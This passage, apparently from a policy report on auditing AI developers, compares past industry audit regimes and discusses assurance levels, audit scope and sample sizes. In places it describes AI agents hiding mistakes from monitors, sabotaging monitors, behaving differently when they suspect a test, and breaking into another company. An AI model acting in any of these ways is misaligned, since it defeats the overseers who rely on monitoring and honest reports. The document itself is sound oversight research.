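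The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what a company had to set up, but not what it had to achieve. One code required continuing reductions in waste, for example, but a company could choose how much to cut and could even meet the requirement by using less office paper. Each year, each company graded its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

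Companies accepted it because these terms let them move at their own pace while sharing in any improvement in the industry's reputation. Large companies with well-known names had the most to gain from a better reputation.

#### What King and Lenox measured

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. It used data on 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from the US government's register of toxic releases for 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members at any given time after 1990.

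They weighted each of 246 chemicals by how toxic it was and added up each plant's releases. Big plants and plants in dirty sectors release more whatever their managers do, so King and Lenox estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release in its sector that year, and compared it with the real figure:

*relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for that size, sector and year*

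A positive result meant that a plant was dirtier than its peers. King and Lenox then averaged the results across each company's plants and tracked that average from year to year.

Dirtier companies were more likely to be members, which fits the worry that a programme without checks attracts companies that need protection from criticism. Members also improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. The industry as a whole cut its weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so members got cleaner, but only non-members began improving faster after 1990.

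The finding that members did worse is weaker than it looks. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that test relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their releases more honestly, which would make them look dirtier than other companies. King and Lenox suggest that the programme might have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. It is safer to conclude only that they found no sign that membership made a company improve faster, at least in toxic releases.

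#### What outside certification added

King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this probably needs "informed outsiders" who can check members and punish them. The industry did some of this. By 2002 it had replaced the codes with a management system and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to get outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a government report that credited this research with directly helping the programme "achieve its promise".

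Later measurements are less encouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found that certification had, on average, no discernible effect on emissions. The study followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after the change to third-party certification, using a statistical method meant to correct for companies choosing whether to join.

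In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic made a similar comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant average effect. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The emissions study is less likely to have missed one for that reason, because plants report emissions every year.

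One likely reason is that the certifiers were checking a management system. A plant can have a complete set of procedures and still pollute as much as before, and an honest certifier would have to pass it. If that was the reason, better auditors would not have helped much, because the standard required them to check the wrong thing.

### Writing the missing checks into an AI audit

The announced visits to PIP also show why repeating an audit may add little. If each visit independently had a 30% chance of catching a fraud, all eight visits would miss it only about 6% of the time. But PIP's employees could hide the gel in the same way every time, so if the first visit missed the fraud, later visits probably would too. Annual AI audits will have this weakness if the developer always knows which week, systems and tests to prepare for.

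Surprise audits may be easier to arrange at an AI developer than at a factory, because auditors don't have to visit. They can pick a past week at random and ask for its complete monitoring logs, which takes little staff time and gives the developer no chance to behave better that week. This works only if the developer keeps full logs and can't easily edit them, so the protocol should require both. A developer that objects to unannounced visits as disruptive would have less reason to object to this.

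Checking paperwork can still be useful, since PIP's own records contained the best evidence against the company. The mistake was to check that each set of records was in order without comparing them. An AI auditor could compare the computing power a developer bought or rented with the total used by its declared training runs. A large gap might mean an undeclared model. It might also mean idle chips or many small experiments, and developers could fairly object, as TÜV did, that the calculation is complicated. But the auditor only needs a gap large enough to justify asking about it, and the protocol can set that threshold in advance.

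An audit that relies on the developer's records may miss deliberate deception. In the scheme that Brundage and colleagues propose, only the highest of four assurance levels lets an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026, they judged that the best current audits reached only the lowest level and that the top two levels were not yet feasible. Auditors working below the highest level should therefore state in their reports that they assume the developer's records are genuine.

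Penalties are the hardest part to add to a voluntary audit. King and Lenox point out that American competition law often limits how far companies in an industry can punish one another. Courts can be slow, too. TÜV had to pay some provisional damages after the 2013 ruling, but the first final awards to the women came only in 2026, almost 16 years after the fraud became known. A protocol can still attach a consequence to a bad result. For example, the developer could agree in advance that if auditors defeat its monitoring, it will stop giving AI agents new permissions until the auditors have tested a fix.

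## Earlier regimes that tried to stay strict

Some audit regimes were designed to be demanding and lasted for decades. The four below required much more of companies than the Karachi certificate or Responsible Care did, and companies resisted all of them.

| Regime | What companies had to accept | What kept them in | How it weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US computer security evaluation, from 1983 | Close examination of a product's design and security features | Purchasing rules for defence and intelligence agencies | Lower grades and narrower tests |
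| Sarbanes-Oxley section 404, from 2004 | A yearly outside audit of financial controls | The law, for companies listed in the US | Exemptions |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979 | Confidential inspections by industry peers | Insurance, other utilities and a regulator that could close plants | Slow repairs at companies that ignored it |
| Bangladesh Accord, from 2013 | Public inspection reports and a binding duty to get faults fixed | A contract that unions could enforce | Missed deadlines, then a handover to a body that included factory owners |

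### Computer security evaluation

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Orange Book, which set criteria for grading the security of commercial computer systems. Grades ran from D, for minimal protection, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system had to control who could open which files and log what users did. Systems graded B1 or higher also had to enforce secrecy labels, so that no program could copy secret data into a file open to people without clearance. For A1, the vendor had to use formal proof techniques to show that the system's specification matched a mathematical model of security. A centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) ran the evaluations.

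Vendors soon found that they had misjudged what each grade required. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that an early draft gave IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of a C2 candidate. The final version had no examples, and in 1984 RACF got only a C1. Evaluators then began asking for design documents at C2 and B1 that vendors believed belonged to the higher grades. In 1988 an entry on the evaluators' and vendors' shared forum defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Vendors can budget for strict requirements if they know them in advance, which this definition made impossible.

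The top grades also had few buyers. Digital Equipment started work on an A1 system in 1981 and was still testing it with customers in late 1989. By then its hardware was old, and customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Lipner, who managed the project, cancelled it in 1990, so he isn't a neutral historian of the regime. But Honeywell's A1 system, the first to reach that grade, sold fewer than 30 units. Agencies would ask for strong security in tenders, then waive the requirement because the cheaper products were newer.

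The government responded in 1987 by requiring agencies that handled national security information to use systems graded C2, the lowest useful grade, under the slogan "C2 by '92". The programme completed about three evaluations a year up to 1990 and 17 in 1994, though some were repeat evaluations of the same product. The buyer's mandate evidently brought products into the programme, but mostly at the lower grades.

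#### Common Criteria

By the late 1990s vendors had to go through separate evaluations in the United States and Europe. An international standard called Common Criteria replaced both. Under it, vendors chose and paid a commercial laboratory, and a government body checked the laboratory's work (in the United States, the National Information Assurance Partnership, or NIAP). From July 2002, with some exceptions, US agencies could buy security products for national security systems only if the products had passed evaluation.

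The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the scheme in *Information Assurance* (2006). Vendors needed about six months to write the required documents before testing could begin. Of 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 10 said the products on the approved list weren't the latest versions. But the evaluations found problems, and each led to two or three fixes on average. Six of seven vendors said the process had improved how they developed products.

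But a vendor could also deal with a flaw by removing the flawed feature from the evaluation. Nobody could say how much safer the scheme made products overall, because laboratories had signed non-disclosure agreements with vendors and NIAP had never collected their findings. An AI protocol could avoid the problem of missing data by letting auditors pool counts of faults and fixes without naming developers.

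Independent researchers supplied some of the missing evidence. According to Lipner, their discoveries made it clear that evaluated products did no better under attack than others. The member countries eventually concluded that the detailed design reviews had brought no benefit. They moved to protection profiles, which list the security features that a type of product needs and the tests for each. In September 2012 all of them backed the new approach, but the CCRA Management Committee's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that two objected to a tighter limit on which certificates countries would accept from one another. Countries had accepted certificates up to level 4 of the scheme's seven levels. Outside the shared profiles, they would now accept them only up to level 2. The new arrangement took effect in 2014.

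This retreat lost less than it seems. Giving up months of design review was sensible if it didn't make products harder to attack. NIAP (2023) also advertises the profiles to vendors as faster, cheaper and more predictable. But a narrow test is risky because somebody has to choose what it covers.

When a vendor chooses how its product is tested, some functions can go untested. The software company Ivanti sold a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect securely to an office network from elsewhere. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) found that Ivanti had the product tested as a general network device, so the laboratory never tested its VPN functions. This was unusual, since over 97% of the VPNs on the list had been tested against the VPN profile.

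The timing was as bad as the scope. The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in October 2023, but in January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The laboratory did a limited retest on 6 February, Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw two days later, and NIAP certified the product on 23 February without knowing about it. The product was still on the approved list in July 2025. NIAP has since required vendors to choose a profile that covers a product's core feature, and agreed to search for new flaws just before it certifies each product. An AI audit needs both rules, because developers can update a model between the last test and the report.

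### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Under Section 404(a), managers must assess their company's internal controls over financial reporting, such as the rule that the person who approves a payment can't also record it. Under Section 404(b), an outside auditor must give its own opinion on those controls. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which writes the rules for auditors, inspects their work and can fine or ban them.

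The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) estimated in 2003 that section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would cost a company about $91,000 a year. When Financial Executives International, an association of finance managers, surveyed 217 companies after the first year, the average was $4.36 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, since the SEC left out the auditor's fee and the surveyed companies were larger than average. Even so, the gap destroyed much of the initial goodwill toward the law.

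Part of the cost came from the PCAOB's first standard for these audits, issued in 2004. Auditors who feared the new inspectors tested large numbers of minor controls and audited the managers' own assessment process. The PCAOB replaced the standard in 2007. The new one required auditors to start with the accounts most likely to contain a serious error, let them rely more on work the company had already done, and no longer required an opinion on the managers' process. In an SEC survey published in 2009, companies subject to 404(b) reported that their average total cost had fallen from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million.

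The saving of a fifth was useful but left most of the burden in place, and the revision may also have reduced rigour. When PCAOB inspectors examined 309 of these audits in 2010, they found that in 46 of them the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on the controls. Nobody ran the same inspection under both standards, so the revision may not be the cause. The more useful lesson for AI is that the PCAOB was checking the auditors at all, and Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI.

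#### Who escaped, and what the audits improved

Small companies fought 404(b) hardest. The SEC repeatedly postponed it for companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010. In 2012 Congress also exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. The SEC has since proposed much broader exemptions. The Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that about 60% of the companies still subject to 404(b) would become exempt. The centre represents audit firms, which earn fees from the rule, and it opposes the exemptions.

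GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) supports the complaint about cost. It found that larger companies paid more in total, but the burden was proportionally heavier for smaller ones. At a House hearing that year, the head of Arcutis, a maker of skin treatments founded in 2016, said the company had spent $11 million on 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Allen (2025) told Congress that the audits may also reduce innovation at young companies, whatever their size. AI developers are young companies that spend heavily on research, so they would probably make the same argument.

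Evidence on the benefits is thinner. GAO looked at 100 companies that had to correct their published accounts in 2022 and 2023. Of the 56 exempt from the outside audit, 41 (73%) reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 26 of the 44 (59%) that were required to have one. The difference favours the audits, but with groups this small it could easily be due to chance, and GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent companies in general.

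Ge, Koester and McVay's broader estimate, in *Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) Exemption* (2017), is that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014 but lost $719 million in earnings because they left faulty controls unrepaired. If that is roughly right, many small companies fought an audit that would have paid for itself. However, the estimate depends on predicting which companies had faults they didn't disclose. Managers also see the auditor's bill long before any such loss.

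Lawrence Cunningham of the University of Delaware also objected at the hearing that good controls don't guarantee accurate accounts. Responsible Care had a similar problem when its certifiers checked chemical companies' management systems and emissions didn't fall. Section 404 is less vulnerable to this problem because the same auditor also examines the accounts.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

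The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 frightened every company that ran an American nuclear plant, because another accident anywhere could have closed all the plants. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every operator joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared danger.

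INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who spend about two weeks reading records and watching operators and maintenance crews at work. An operator can follow a written procedure badly, and someone who does the same job elsewhere will notice. INPO then grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5.

The reports are confidential. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, can read them but doesn't publish them, so the public has to trust a system it can't inspect. A campaign group sued to obtain some reports that INPO had voluntarily given the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. INPO argued that plant staff would stop speaking freely if their words might appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

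Inside the industry there is much less secrecy. Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the companies' chief executives one another's grades. An executive whose plant did badly had to sit among peers who knew that the plant endangered their own businesses. The utilities' mutual insurer added financial pressure by making INPO membership a condition of cover and taking the grades into account in its premiums.

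#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this pressure on its own. INPO had criticised the plant for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, had promised improvements that didn't last. In March 1987 the NRC learned that control room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down.

Philadelphia Electric's first recovery plan concentrated on the operators, but INPO thought the real problem was the company's management. Early in 1988, INPO's president told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and that corporate management had failed. The company's president resigned soon afterwards, and its chairman retired early. The NRC allowed the plant to restart in 1989.

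INPO identified a fault in senior management and helped remove the people responsible, which can be read as a success. But it had known about serious problems for years, and the decisive step was an order that only the regulator could give. INPO's confidential grades worked on executives who cared what their peers thought, and Philadelphia Electric's leaders apparently didn't care enough until their plant was already closed and losing money.

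American plants improved greatly under INPO. They produced less than 60% of their possible output around 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Tighter regulation, new owners and competition in electricity markets also contributed, and because every plant joined INPO, there is no comparison group for measuring its effect. The system also missed a serious problem at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The acid had been leaking for years, despite inspections by both INPO and the NRC.

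### The Bangladesh Accord

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. The year before, TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the breast implant case, had carried out a social audit of one of the factories in the building. In May 2013, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. More than 200 brands eventually joined, covering about 1,600 factories.

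The brands took on most of the obligations. Each paid for the programme in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. Engineers working for the Accord, not for the factory or any single brand, inspected buildings for structural, fire and electrical faults. The Accord named the factory in each report it published, and included a repair plan and its progress. Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, for example through loans or higher prices, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them.

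Brands and unions had equal votes on the governing committee, with a chair from the International Labour Organization. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to arbitration and enforce the result in the courts of the brand's own country. The unions brought cases against two brands in 2016, and both settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs. No other regime in this section gave the people a missed fault would harm, or their representatives, a way to force action.

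#### The rival Alliance

That power also drove some companies away. Gap said it wouldn't accept terms that could expose it to lawsuits in American courts. In July 2013 Gap, Walmart and other North American companies set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. It used similar technical standards, published inspection results and helped with loans. But companies controlled its board, unions weren't parties to it, and its members took on much weaker legal commitments.

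The two programmes reported surprisingly similar repair rates. The Accord reported that factories had fixed about 85% of the faults from its first inspections when its first five years ended in 2018. The Alliance reported 93% when it closed that December. The Alliance's higher rate doesn't show that its milder contract worked better, because it covered fewer than half as many factories and each programme measured itself. The rates also count a missing fuse-box label the same as a missing fire exit, and they can rise when a programme expels a factory that won't make repairs.

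The Alliance's result counts against the idea that only a union-enforced contract can get buildings fixed. But the Alliance was competing with the stricter Accord in the same city, under heavy press attention, and many factories supplied members of both. It might have done less without the Accord. AI developers that prefer a mild protocol could likewise behave better because a rival has accepted a strict one.

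Most Accord factories missed their original repair deadlines, and fire alarms and sprinklers were among the slowest items. Fewer brands signed the 2018 renewal than the original agreement. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government resented a foreign body that could cut off a factory's customers, and for two years a court order threatened to force the Accord out of the country. In 2020 it handed its inspections to a new local council made up of factory owners, brands and unions. Brands signed another binding agreement in 2021, but they had lost some control over the inspections.

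### What strictness depended on, and what AI lacks

Refusing had serious consequences in all the regimes that stayed strict. A nuclear operator outside INPO would have lost its insurance and faced a hostile regulator, and a listed company can avoid section 404 only by qualifying for an exemption or leaving the stock market. Brands could refuse the Accord, as Gap did, but after Rana Plaza they had to take some action. Vendors faced no such pressure to seek the Orange Book's higher grades, and almost no products received them. One specialist says in Jackson's *The Common Criteria* (2007) that a company that finds evaluation isn't worth the cost will skip it, and then nobody benefits. Like those vendors, AI developers can still mostly refuse strict evaluation without serious consequences.

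Someone other than the audited company also had power over the result. This was the unions for the Accord, the PCAOB for section 404, and the chief executives of other utilities, backed by the NRC, for INPO. Publication mattered less than one might expect, since INPO published nothing and the Accord published almost everything. Confidential findings seem to work when they reach somebody who can punish the company and has a reason to. In AI, an auditor can usually report a damaging confidential finding only to the developer that caused the problem.

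INPO is the most appealing model for AI because developers, like nuclear utilities, share a reputation and know more about their systems than any government does. But most American utilities had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so a company could show another how it ran a reactor without losing customers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI compete for customers, and their safety practices overlap with the methods that make their models better. Their chief executives could still compare grades without exchanging those methods. An AI version would also need every important developer to join, including some in China, and it would lack the support of a regulator as powerful as the NRC, which can close a plant.

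The other large difference is the speed of change. A factory's concrete columns stay in place after an inspection, and a reactor's design lasts for decades. Operating systems changed while they were being evaluated, and AI models change even faster. Auditors should therefore examine most closely what changes slowly at a developer, such as its monitoring, its security and how it decides on a release. Tests of individual models have to be quick enough to repeat, or developers will have the same good reason to drop them that computer vendors had.

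Companies' complaints about cost were often accurate, and the regimes survived best when they changed how they checked companies but still required the check. The 2007 audit standard did this by cutting tests of minor controls. The exemptions for small companies instead removed the audit, regardless of how good a company's controls were. When a developer objects that a check takes too much staff time, the drafter can ask which steps have ever found a fault and cut the others first. That requires records of what each step found, which NIAP didn't have after nearly a decade of evaluations.

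## Choosing what to check and how much assurance to promise

The drafter first decides which claim the auditor will test, and which models and period it covers. "Our monitoring works" is too vague to test. A better claim would be that, from July to September, an AI agent hid a mistake in fewer than 1 in 500 of the work sessions that the monitoring passed as clean. An auditor could show that claim to be false, and a reader can see that it doesn't cover October or the models that customers use.

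### Writing the claim

Different kinds of claim need different tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold up, and how it compares with other models. To find out what a model can do, testers should give it a large budget of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) and the best available harness, the software that supplies it with tools, memory and repeated attempts. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. A score from a small budget is therefore only a lower limit on what the model can do.

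To compare two models, testers should keep the budget and scoring the same, even if that makes both models look weaker than they are. To test a claim about safeguards, they should use the strongest attack that the relevant kind of attacker could manage. A test by amateurs, for example, can't support a claim that safeguards stop experts.

The playbook does not cover claims about misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. These are harder to test because a model may behave well only when it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI describes a test in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test. The good result is therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves when it does not suspect a test.

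The claim also has to name the right models. An accurate finding about one model can mislead people about the whole company, which may have unreleased models or models that have been stolen. Brundage and colleagues point out that somebody may also change a filter or add a tool after the test, and that a model may refuse a dangerous request in one chat but help with it piece by piece across several. A protocol should therefore list the models and settings the audit covers and the main ones it doesn't.

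Readers will use a claim about July to September to judge what the developer is doing now, so the protocol should specify when the conclusion expires. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions to lapse automatically once an assumption behind them stops being true, but they admit that nobody has agreed how big a change has to be to count. A drafter can avoid much of that argument by listing the changes that would make a conclusion lapse, such as a new model version, new permissions for AI agents or a different monitor.

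### The four AI Assurance Levels

An audit can test the same claim lightly or thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how thorough an audit is. They also give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model from the outside, its chain of thought, a few internal documents and key staff | Most of what the developer says, including how it trained the model |
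| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of computing power, past incidents and release decisions, and staff from several teams | That the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | The full internals of every model, training data, live monitoring of training and use, and any process or relevant employee | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
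| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, physical checks on chips and inspections at short notice | That nobody has a way of cheating that well-funded experts don't know about |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor could say that it had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules for that model. AAL-2 is a large improvement because the auditor checks documents against direct evidence, and so can catch careless work, cherry-picked results and written rules that the developer doesn't follow.

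An AAL-2 audit still can't reliably catch a hidden training run or a long deception such as PIP's switch to industrial gel. An auditor at that level might have exposed the switch by comparing the purchase records with the number of implants, but could not have promised to.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for every developer whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders, which they suggest might be companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits and expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn matched AAL-2 in its length, access to internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only the pace of research.

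#### Why the top two levels are out of reach

An AAL-3 auditor has to account for nearly all of the developer's computing power to rule out a hidden training run. Brundage and colleagues call this technically challenging and say auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about computing power on trust. AAL-3 also requires full access to the models, and that access must not create a new way to steal them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that lets an outsider test a model while protecting both sides' secrets, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

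Some obstacles are organisational. At AAL-3, someone other than the developer must fund the audit, and an oversight body must be able to read the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself. AAL-4 adds several independent teams and probably a government. It is meant to convince people who expect the developer to cheat, and Brundage and colleagues compare it to checking compliance with an arms control treaty.

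A January 2026 estimate was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if serious investment began soon. That looks optimistic, because METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, the deepest any developer has announced, excludes model architecture and so falls short of what AAL-3 requires.

A single grade can also hide differences within an audit. An auditor may interview staff across the company, as at AAL-2, but test the model only from the outside, as at AAL-1. Grading each claim separately would be more informative. It would also make negotiation easier, since a developer could accept AAL-2 for its monitoring but agree only to AAL-1 for its training methods.

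No grade of assurance available today justifies calling a system safe. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe, though it values them as a check on companies' claims.

### Specific claims or a broad survey

Auditors and developers disagree about how much an audit should cover. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, has focused its work at OpenAI on a few specific claims. METR wants a broad survey of the ways a developer could lose control of its AI. The industry's principles give developers more choice over what an audit covers.

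#### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month project to find out whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment or the company's controls. Apollo will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026): that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

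A claim like this gives the auditor something to refute. If Apollo finds evidence in the internal logs that a model sabotaged a monitor, the third claim is false, and OpenAI can't easily argue that the finding is irrelevant. The developer also knows roughly which records and staff the auditor will need. Vendors never had that certainty under the Orange Book, because evaluators could call anything "security relevant".

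The claims depend on one another, however. A search of the logs that finds no subversion is weak evidence if the model can subvert without leaving a trace, so the third claim is only as reliable as the fourth. The second has a similar weakness, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders need access to models' internals because a model may not mention this recognition in its chain of thought. Checking a narrow claim can therefore require very deep access.

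An audit of agreed claims is likely to leave faults outside those claims unexamined. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. Mowshowitz objects that none of OpenAI's four outside assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A company could pass all four and still routinely ignore its release rules.

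#### METR's survey

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes METR's October 2026 proposal as an attempt at a comprehensive method for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. According to Mowshowitz, METR had asked to analyse incidents inside companies, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported that METR also wanted private interviews with staff, prompt publication and openness about limits on access. METR said auditors experimenting on unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

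The main argument for a survey is that nobody yet knows all the ways these systems fail. An auditor listing claims about OpenAI's agents in early 2026 might well have left out the possibility that they would break into another AI company. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by someone who had just run a months-long assessment of several AI companies, criticizes the requirement that evaluators justify in advance why each piece of information they want to publish bears on misalignment. In a young science, people often learn why something matters only after they have seen it.

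But a survey can produce more material than the auditor can read. Two METR employees and a colleague from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time would have helped, but a wider survey would have given them even more material to analyze.

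A survey also rarely ends in a clear pass or fail, which makes it harder for the developer to know what to fix and for the public to know what the audit ruled out. And a company that can't predict what the auditor will ask for has a legitimate reason to hesitate before signing.

#### Assessments "where appropriate"

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate". An assessor can check the developer's own work, test its conclusions by a different method, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum suggests that checking the developer's work may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, while a model close to one might also need independent tests.

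There is a good practical case for this. The Forum notes that few organisations can do rigorous assessments, and it would be wasteful to use their time on weak models. Some tests are also too expensive for outsiders. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company trained its freely downloadable gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few outsiders could have repeated this, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods over several weeks instead. It changed the training process in response to their advice and published its reasons for rejecting some of it.

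The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that such reviews have limits. A reviewer who reads about a test can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs it, and documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it works in practice.

A larger problem is who decides what is appropriate. If a developer skips independent tests because its own measurements put its model far from a threshold, it is relying on results that an auditor should check. A protocol can fix this by naming the events that trigger an independent test, such as the release of any model more capable than the last one audited.

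By default, OpenAI also gives assessors access to models meant for release, and it gives deeper access only when an evaluation needs it. Under its newer rules for embedded assessors, which Mowshowitz quotes, each engagement starts with "an agreed scope". Agreeing on the scope in advance protects both sides, since a developer can't quietly narrow the audit after bad early findings. But it also lets the developer exclude an awkward question before anyone has investigated it.

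#### Combining them

The earlier formula for counting faults helps compare these approaches. Suppose an audit of a few specific claims covers 40% of the risk and finds 60% of the faults within those claims. A survey covers 90% of the risk but finds only 25% of the faults in what it covers, because the auditor has less time for each part. The audit of specific claims would find 24% of all faults and the survey about 23%, so neither is clearly better.

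If the developer picks the claims to be audited, it will tend to offer the ones it is surest of. If those cover only 10% of the risk, the audit can't find more than about 10% of the faults, however well the auditor works. So the auditor should choose at least some of the claims. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as problems emerge.

The most workable compromise is probably to agree on the claims to check and reserve perhaps a fifth of the auditor's time for leads it chooses. The developer can still budget for the whole audit, and an auditor that finds something like PIP's missing gel purchases has the right to pursue it. METR's agreement with OpenAI has some of this flexibility, since METR sets its own priorities within the single training run it will examine.

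### How many records to read

Many claims come down to how often something goes wrong in a large pile of records, and an auditor can read only some of them. Let *p* be the share of records that contain a fault. If the auditor picks *n* records at random and recognises every fault it sees, then

*chance of finding no faults = (1 − p)ⁿ*

The auditor can then find the fault rate *p* at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring. This rate, the 95% upper bound, is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were any higher, at least 95 samples in 100 would contain a fault.

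If an auditor checks 300 random records and finds no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%, but a sample that size can easily miss rarer faults. If 1 record in 1,000 has a fault, 300 random records have only a 26% chance of including one. The auditor needs about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance.

Reviewers also miss things. If they recognise a share *s* of the faults they read, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *s*):

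| Clean records read | Upper bound if reviewers spot every fault | Upper bound if they miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Reviewers who miss half the faults therefore need to read about 6,000 records to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000. At ten minutes a record, that takes 1,000 hours. Having two people read each record takes even longer. Even if their misses were unrelated, they would catch three-quarters of the faults and need about 4,000 records, which means 8,000 readings. When records are plentiful, it is better to read more of them once than fewer of them twice.

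An auditor can estimate *s* by planting a fair number of known faults among the records and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 20 out of 40, the best estimate is 50%, but the true share could plausibly be as low as 36%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if an AI agent has tried to hide the real ones. If reviewers recognise only 1 in 100 of those, then 3,000 clean records give an upper bound of 10% on the fault rate, which is nearly useless.

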